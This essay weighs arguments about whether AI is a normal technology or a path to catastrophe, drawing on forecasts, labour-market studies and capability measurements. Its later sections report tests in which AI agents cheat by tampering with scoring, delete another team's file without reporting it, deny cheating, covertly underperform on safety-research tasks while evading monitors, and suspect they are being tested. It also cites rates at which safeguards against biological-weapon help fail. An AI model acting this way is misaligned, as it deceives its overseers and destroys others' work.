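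Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a later AI Snake Oil post that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, is not a milestone, because no threshold of ability leads to sudden effects. But in November 2025 they published an essay with several of their opponents in *Asterisk* magazine. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it reached a strong form of AGI, and that a strong AGI built and put to use in the near future would not be normal. Much of their disagreement is therefore about when anyone will build a strong AGI.

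### What those who warn take from history

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, make the most extreme case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than writing it line by line, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody then knows what goals it has picked up. In Palladium's summary, Yudkowsky concludes that a sufficiently intelligent machine would by default exterminate humanity while pursuing its own goals, unless researchers matched those goals to human ones (known as alignment) on the first try.

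The book takes its comparisons more from engineering than from past panics. One is the space probe, which nobody can bring back for repairs after launch. Many probes have worked the first time, but their builders knew what every part was for, and AI developers don't know this about their systems.

The book's title is as confident as anything C. P. Snow said about nuclear bombs. But Snow gave a deadline, and Yudkowsky refuses to give dates, so a year without catastrophe cannot count against him. Readers have to examine the steps of his argument instead. Researchers can test on present systems whether training produces goals that nobody intended, but they cannot test the book's claim that a far more capable machine would succeed in killing everyone, which rests only on argument and analogy.

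Sceptics often respond to warnings about AI by listing old panics. In the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asks how a mistaken fear of coffee could be evidence about AI. The coffee example shows that people can be wrong about something new, which nobody denies, but not that they usually are.

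### From "possible" to "soon"

Landau-Taylor thinks the mistake usually comes when people turn a sound argument that something is possible into a claim that it is near. According to Palladium, popular alarms since 1918 have mostly followed the same pattern. Careful thinkers describe something that would destroy civilisation if taken to an extreme, such as covering the whole earth with radioactive cobalt. Some of them then make looser assumptions and vividly describe a disaster within a decade or two. The public remembers the disaster but not the assumptions, and loses interest after 20 or 30 years.

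Alexander and others published the forecast *AI 2027* in April 2025. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes its darker ending, in which an AI infects almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030 and drones kill the survivors. Critics took the title as a date for the apocalypse, so the authors added a note saying that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI, and that their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2032. These claims are consistent, because someone who gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance and each later year a little less thinks 2027 is the most likely year, but also thinks AGI will probably arrive after 2027.

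The Social Science Research Council's *The AI Apocalypse* finds that apocalyptic AI scenarios share the pattern of religious prophecy, in which a prophet gives warning, a time of trials follows, and in the end human survival is at stake. This pattern may explain why the scenarios spread, but a true warning could also follow it.

Landau-Taylor accepts that superhuman AI might be dangerous, but mainly disputes that it is close. Sceptics' forecasts on that point have been poor. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous" in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), has doubted since 2019 that AI would get much more intelligent. Alexander (2026) reviews Pinker's record in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. In 2022, AI models could not reliably add one trophy to two others on a table, and Pinker guessed that bigger models would not solve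 the problem. The next generation could do such sums, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) concludes that people should trust those who warn about AI, because they have been right about it for ten years while the critics who called it a con have been wrong. That record is a fair reason to believe them about what AI will be able to do, but a weaker reason to believe them about extinction. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the people who did best on short-term questions were not clearly more worried than the rest.

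Pinker's deeper objection is that intelligence is not a single quantity that can go on rising. He argues that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that psychologists have found a general factor of mental ability in animals as different as rats and primates, and that the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets. This answers the point about uneven ability better than the point about observation and experiment. An AI that reasons better than any biologist must still wait for cells to grow, which would slow it down but might not keep people safe.

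Pinker reports that Alexander puts the chance of AI killing everyone between one in five and one in three. According to Robbins's satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points". Robbins also notes that both men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it.

### Four claimed differences

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, writes that many people who work on AI safety believe AI will do most of the work of improving AI within a few years. They believe this will quickly produce machines far more capable than people, and that the world will then change much faster than it did with electricity or the internet. If they are right, the record of earlier machines is a poor guide, though each supposed difference between AI and those machines has at least a partial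 precedent.

Machines have replaced mental work before. A "computer" was once a person who did sums for a living, until electronic machines took over the work. Those people moved into jobs that the machines could not do, but an AI that could think about anything might do those jobs too. American horses show what happens to workers when machines can do everything employers want from them. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, after tractors and lorries had replaced them. People are better placed than horses because they own property and can vote. But no group of people has yet faced a machine that could do all their possible jobs, so if AI becomes that general, the recovery of employment after 1850 is a poor guide to what would follow.

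The fear of a machine that acts by itself is old. *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (Kitson, 2026) describes how newspapers in the 1940s warned that the electronic computer could become "the monster in control" and reduce people to "degenerate serfs". Those computers did only what their operators had set them up to do. But people have released things they could not control. In 1859 a landowner released about two dozen rabbits in Australia, and within about fifty years their descendants had overrun much of the continent. In 1988 a student's program copied itself across the early internet far faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of computers. Neither the rabbits nor the program could work out what people were planning and prepare for it. A machine that could do so would be new, and researchers now test AI models for signs of this ability.

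Some earlier technologies also helped to improve themselves. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers have long used computers to design better chips. People still had to do the inventing, and this limited the pace. Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of AI research and works *k* times as fast as people. If the tasks have to follow one another, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

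1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s* ÷ *k*)

If AI does half the work a hundred times as fast, research goes about twice as fast. If it does 90 per cent of the work at that speed, research goes about nine times as fast. While people do the last tenth, research cannot go more than ten times as fast, however fast the AI is. That limit disappears only if AI takes over everything, and experiments may still take time after that. Von Foerster's population formula failed when families became smaller, which shows how this kind of feedback loop can end. A loop with no people in it would have no real precedent, but that does not mean it would run without limit.

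AI has spread quickly, but so have other things. Radio spread through American homes in less than twenty years, and the influenza of 1918 went round the world in months. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in late 2022, had about 100 million users in roughly two months. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that opening a website is far easier than reorganising a hospital. This is a good argument that AI will not take most jobs overnight. It is much less relevant to an AI that escapes from a laboratory or helps someone design a germ, because neither danger depends on hospitals adopting AI.

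### Insiders who warn

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" the automated development of AI. In September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, also called for a slowdown. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

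David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that established firms would use the rules to keep out competitors. Others suspect that the warnings are a form of advertising. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, notes that frightening stories draw bigger audiences and that companies have learned to use them to gain attention. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable on the subject. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* says that the industry imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity.

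Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Some insiders risked a lot of money to speak freely. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Of the three "godfathers of AI", Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are very worried, while Yann LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, is not.

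Alexander overstates one of his points, because Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak more freely. Landau-Taylor also objects in Palladium that collecting researchers' predictions about superhuman AI gives no evidence of when it will arrive. The survey is still good evidence that the worry did not begin as a marketing plan, though it is poor evidence that the worry is correct.

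Amodei's history shows the same thing. Alexander points out that in 2013, before he worked in technology, Amodei was already discussing the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He is therefore very likely sincere, but his belief cannot have come from anything he saw inside an AI company. Palladium reports that Yudkowsky's predictions helped inspire Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk to set up their companies, so people who already thought AI would be enormously powerful were probably especially likely to end up running AI companies.

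A job at an AI company provides knowledge that is useful on narrow questions, but not the knowledge needed to predict whether humanity will survive. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic for about three years in total, resigned in September and said on television that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defends Coxon against personal attacks and thinks an ex-employee can reliably report what people in those companies believe.

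In earlier cases, people who made a technology were often right to worry about it, and only some of them stood to gain commercially. Paul Berg gained nothing by postponing his own experiment. In the 1880s Thomas Edison correctly warned that alternating current, his rival's product, could kill people. The American chemical company DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, resisted limits on them for years. It began to support limits in 1986, when it stood to profit from selling substitutes, but the danger to the ozone layer was real. Sacks may be right that some of Amodei's rules would suit Anthropic, since a large company can afford inspectors more easily than a small one. That would be a reason to rewrite the rules, but it would not settle whether AI is dangerous.

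The larger sums of money support building AI. Tooze repeats a colleague's remark that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Stopping the AI boom might cause one, so executives who call for delay risk lowering the value of their own shares. Yet unlike Berg, who stopped his own work, they are still building the technology.

### Whether talk of catastrophe hides present harms

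*AI Risks* (2023) describes deep divisions among people who warn about AI. Some fear a far-off catastrophe, others are alarmed by what chatbots and faked videos are doing now, and some are thinking of revenue. Marcus, who belongs more to the second group, believes constant talk of the end of the world has made AI's present harms worse. Khan made a milder complaint, writing that talk of new legal regimes should not distract from existing laws.

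Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, false information or lost jobs, which already concerned them more. The study does not show how legislatures divide their time, though, and a parliament that spends a year on extinction may well neglect fraud. Some measures address both kinds of harm. For example, outside testers could check a model for bias while they check whether it will help someone make a weapon.

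### Whether AI will meet its own Luddites

Transformer expects the economic backlash against AI to be noisy and to fail, as the Luddites' did. Britain had as many as a million textile workers, but there were never more than a few thousand active Luddites, and most people wanted cheaper cloth. Similarly, it expects junior lawyers to object to AI that does their work, while their clients enjoy lower fees. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) is impatient with local opposition to AI data centres, but even it calls the fear of greater inequality reasonable and says progress has always brought such disparities.

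The people under threat from AI have more power than the croppers of Yorkshire, most of whom could not vote. Transformer points out that lawyers, doctors, accountants and writers make up a much larger share of the population than skilled weavers did, and have far more influence over politics and the press.

Some of AI's opponents are glad to be called Luddites. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* argues that the original Luddites objected to the concentration of control, and that journalists, teachers and lawmakers should now insist that companies and governments do not decide alone how to use AI. This account fits the framework knitters better than the croppers, who wanted to get rid of the shearing frame.

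*The Nation* (2026) cites the Writers Guild of America, the union of American screenwriters, which went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The union won a contract that bars studios from crediting AI as a writer or making writers use it, but it did not get AI banned from Hollywood. The musicians of the 1940s had similarly ended their recording ban in return for royalties. The contract did not stop the loss of work, and in 2024 *The Hollywood Reporter* wrote that AI was "killing jobs in Hollywood".

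## What has been measured of AI's effects on work and of its dangers

Payroll records now cover more than three years since OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they are better evidence about employment in general than complaints from Hollywood. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has drawn the most attention of any study. Three Stanford economists first published it in August 2025 and updated it this August. Miners took canaries underground because gas killed the birds first, and the economists suspect that young workers are the first to feel AI's effects.

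### Young people in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how far a language model could do their tasks, and split them into five groups. Software development and customer service rank high, and construction ranks low.

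Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15 per cent. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms studied rose by 6 per cent.

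Firms reduced employment mostly by hiring fewer beginners, not by dismissing more of them. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

Critics doubt that AI is the cause. In *Looking for the Ladder*, published by the American think tank Economic Innovation Group, the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) point out that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and then fell sharply. ChatGPT was not released until the end of November. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found similar timing in unemployment insurance records. American interest rates also began to rise in March 2022, making firms more cautious about hiring.

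The Stanford team has a good answer on interest rates. The gap barely changes when the team allows for each occupation's sensitivity to rates, and it kept widening after rates had come down. The team's answer on timing is fair. Exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic and then fell back, but by November 2022 they were roughly where they had been in 2018–19 relative to the least exposed jobs. They have fallen about 18 percentage points further since, and any after-effect of the pandemic should have worn off by now.

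Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap between the groups most and least exposed to AI, from 18 points to 9. The market for graduates may have weakened for some other reason, such as poor schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at what people learn in college, in which case the comparison removes part of the effect it is meant to measure. The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the payroll sample, where large firms are over-represented, but only 2 points in a big government survey, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance. AI has probably caused some of the shortfall, but 19 per cent looks closer to the top of the range than the middle.

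Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, measured unemployment instead. They compared graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026 with graduates of the same age in the four previous summers, with older graduates, and with young people who had no degree. They found no significant rise in unemployment, even when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one. Both studies can be right, because a graduate who wanted to write software but works in a café is employed, though not in a job exposed to AI.

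French records show a pattern like the American one. In *Generative AI*, a study for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) found that since the end of 2022 firms have cut permanent hiring of young people, most of all in occupations exposed to AI. Total employment at firms that use AI heavily was no different from employment at other firms.

### Pay and new kinds of work

Base pay in the Stanford data has followed much the same trend in jobs exposed to AI as in other jobs, although the records leave out bonuses and shares. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found no loss of jobs, but a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth where people use AI most, with the lowest earners worst affected. Averages for a whole occupation would hide a fall in the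 hiring of 22-year-olds, so the Stanford result on jobs could still hold, but the disagreement about pay is harder to resolve.

SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports that when the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had YouGov survey 1,250 American workers this summer, about 3 per cent said AI had cost them a job. That figure doesn't count people whom firms never hired, and the payroll data show most of the damage there. About 6 per cent said they had got a job that did not exist before AI, such as labelling data for it. So new work is appearing, as it did in the railway age, but a survey can't show whether it will last or whether displaced workers will get it.

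None of this resembles the end of hand spinning, but that took decades, and ChatGPT has been available for only four years.

### Measured benefits

*Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) describes a large field study in which an AI assistant made customer-support staff more productive. It helped novices much more than experienced workers, partly by spreading the methods of the best staff. This is good for beginners who have the job, but it may also let the firm manage with fewer beginners.

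Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But AI had sped up thinking of experiments more than doing them, so more scientists said their backlog of untested ideas had grown (41 per cent) than said it had shrunk (25 per cent). These figures are the scientists' own estimates, from a survey for a company that sells AI, and saving time does not necessarily lead to more discoveries.

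Medicine has firmer evidence. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned breast X-rays to be read in the ordinary way or with AI. Radiologists using AI found 29 per cent more cancers and had 44 per cent less reading to do. Wage figures leave out gains of this kind, though finding more cancers does not always save lives.

### If machines could do nearly everything

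Ricardo wrote to McCulloch in June 1821 that if machinery could do all the work that labour did, "there would be no demand for labour", and nobody could consume anything without owning or hiring a machine.

Modern models give a less simple answer. Suppose an accountant earns £40 an hour and AI takes over nine tenths of the job. If only a person can do the last tenth, each accountant can serve ten times as many clients, and pay will rise if people want that much more accounting. If they don't, many accountants will have to leave the trade. Now suppose AI learns to do the last tenth too, and the computing that replaces an hour of the accountant's work costs £2. Then

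wage ≤ cost of the computing that does the same work

and no employer will pay more than £2, unless clients prefer a human being. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, calls such AI "synthetic labor", which a firm can copy almost instantly and run without rest. That is why the £2 could keep falling.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, 2024) models what happens to wages as machines take on harder work. In the model, wages can rise for ever if there is always enough harder work that machines cannot yet do, but they collapse if human work has a maximum difficulty and machines reach it. Wages can also fall earlier if automation frees workers faster than investment creates uses for them. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) similarly finds that under full automation, wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker,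 and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Full automation would not in itself be a collapse of civilisation, because output would be growing, perhaps very fast. Whether most people became poor would depend on who owned the machines and how governments taxed them. MIT's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) applies Acemoglu and Johnson's argument about new tasks and bargaining power to AI. Full automation would weaken both, since a strike is no threat to an employer who can do without the strikers, though people would still have their votes. Nobody has data on full automation, and the models describe its consequences without showing that it is coming.

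### How fast AI is improving

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, gives the same tasks, mostly in software, to models and to skilled people. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes on half its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

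The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. This changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If so, the recent gains are more impressive than the earlier ones.

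A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, and most real jobs come with vaguer instructions than a test does. The figure therefore does not mean that a firm can leave the model alone for 27 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. Models are also weaker at judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful.

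METR has also tried to measure whether AI is speeding up its own development. A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team found most informative.

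If AI did two thirds of research work four times as fast as people, the pace of research would double, according to the formula for partly automated research. That would be a large change, but the research loop would still include people.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October. According to Decrypt, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. Both claims could be true if each advance is harder than the last and the company now needs AI's help to keep up its old pace. If the two claims conflict, a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured index.

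### How AI agents behave in tests

Early this month the security company Gray Swan published figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on how often AI agents cheat. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as editing files, as well as answer questions. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios and repeats each version five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion.

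| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The spread shows that a capable model need not cheat often, which is encouraging. But at 0.8 per cent, an agent that did a million such tasks would still cheat 8,000 times. The scenarios offer chances to cheat that many ordinary tasks do not, so the rate in daily use may be lower.

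In July the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on computer-security tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Scientific American* that AI agents also took unauthorised actions online during British tests.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that a model's cheating on a small task predicts worse behaviour when more is at stake. There is some evidence for this. Anthropic researchers found in August that models which had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

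OpenAI reports in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that it gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety version and about 16 per cent in the other, without saying that it was doing worse. An older model showed almost no gap. The drop was associated with ethical doubts that the model expressed about work such as teaching other models to avoid monitoring. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. But the underperformance was covert and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it, so researchers could mistake poor work for an honest attempt.

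A later version of the same model came first in Gray Swan's test. OpenAI may have fixed the problem by then, or the two tests may measure different things.

All such tests are harder to interpret if a model can tell it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that in 96 per cent of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its conduct. Its good behaviour in those cases is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, though it might behave just as well.

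People can also misuse a model that behaves well. Gray Swan found that a single attempt to get help with a biological weapon defeated the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9 per cent of the time and those of Gemini 4 Neon 6.2 per cent of the time. If each attempt were independent, 24 attempts at the lower rate would give about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Even with a model's answer, a person would still need materials, equipment and skill to make a weapon.

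### From misbehaviour to catastrophe

These results show that AI agents are unreliable and that AI is improving fast. They neither demonstrate a path to collapse nor exclude one. Such a path would need several steps, and the evidence gets thinner towards the end:

| Step | Evidence that it could happen | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|
| AI can carry out large projects by itself | Time horizons double every few months | That the gains extend to work needing judgement |
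| It works against people's wishes, or someone uses it to do harm | Cheating, covertly poor work, gaps in safeguards | That a model holds harmful aims across many tasks |
| People fail to notice or to stop it | Monitors missed poor work, and models suspect tests | That a model could resist a determined effort to shut it down |
| It obtains the means to do enormous damage | Safeguards against helping with weapons sometimes fail | That such help is enough to produce a working weapon |
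| Societies cannot recover | Little beyond the history of plagues and wars | That damage from AI would be worse or more lasting |

If each of these five steps has a 50 per cent chance once the one before it has happened, the whole path has a 3 per cent chance (0.5^5), rising to 59 per cent if each step has a 90 per cent chance. For most of the steps, the evidence is too thin to choose between 50 and 90 per cent. People who multiply the chances in this way also tend to forget that the steps are connected, since a model able to run a large project by itself would be harder to stop.

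METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) makes a narrower judgement about the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. It agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Both judgements can hold because an early-warning threshold should be crossed before the risk becomes high. But those models are now nearly five months old, and METR estimates that time horizons double in less than four months.

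Not every path needs all the steps in this form. Someone who wanted to spread a disease would need a model only to answer questions, not to run projects or have aims of its own. Companies and governments could also gradually hand control to machines, because each decision they handed over saved money. There might then be no single act of misconduct for a test to detect. Gray Swan's 25 scenarios were not designed to measure either danger.

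Earlier disasters provide more evidence about the last step than about the others. The English state survived the Black Death, but the Aztec and Inca states did not survive epidemics and conquest together. A medieval village that had lost half its people could still grow its own food, but a modern city would be in trouble within days if electricity, fuel and deliveries stopped.
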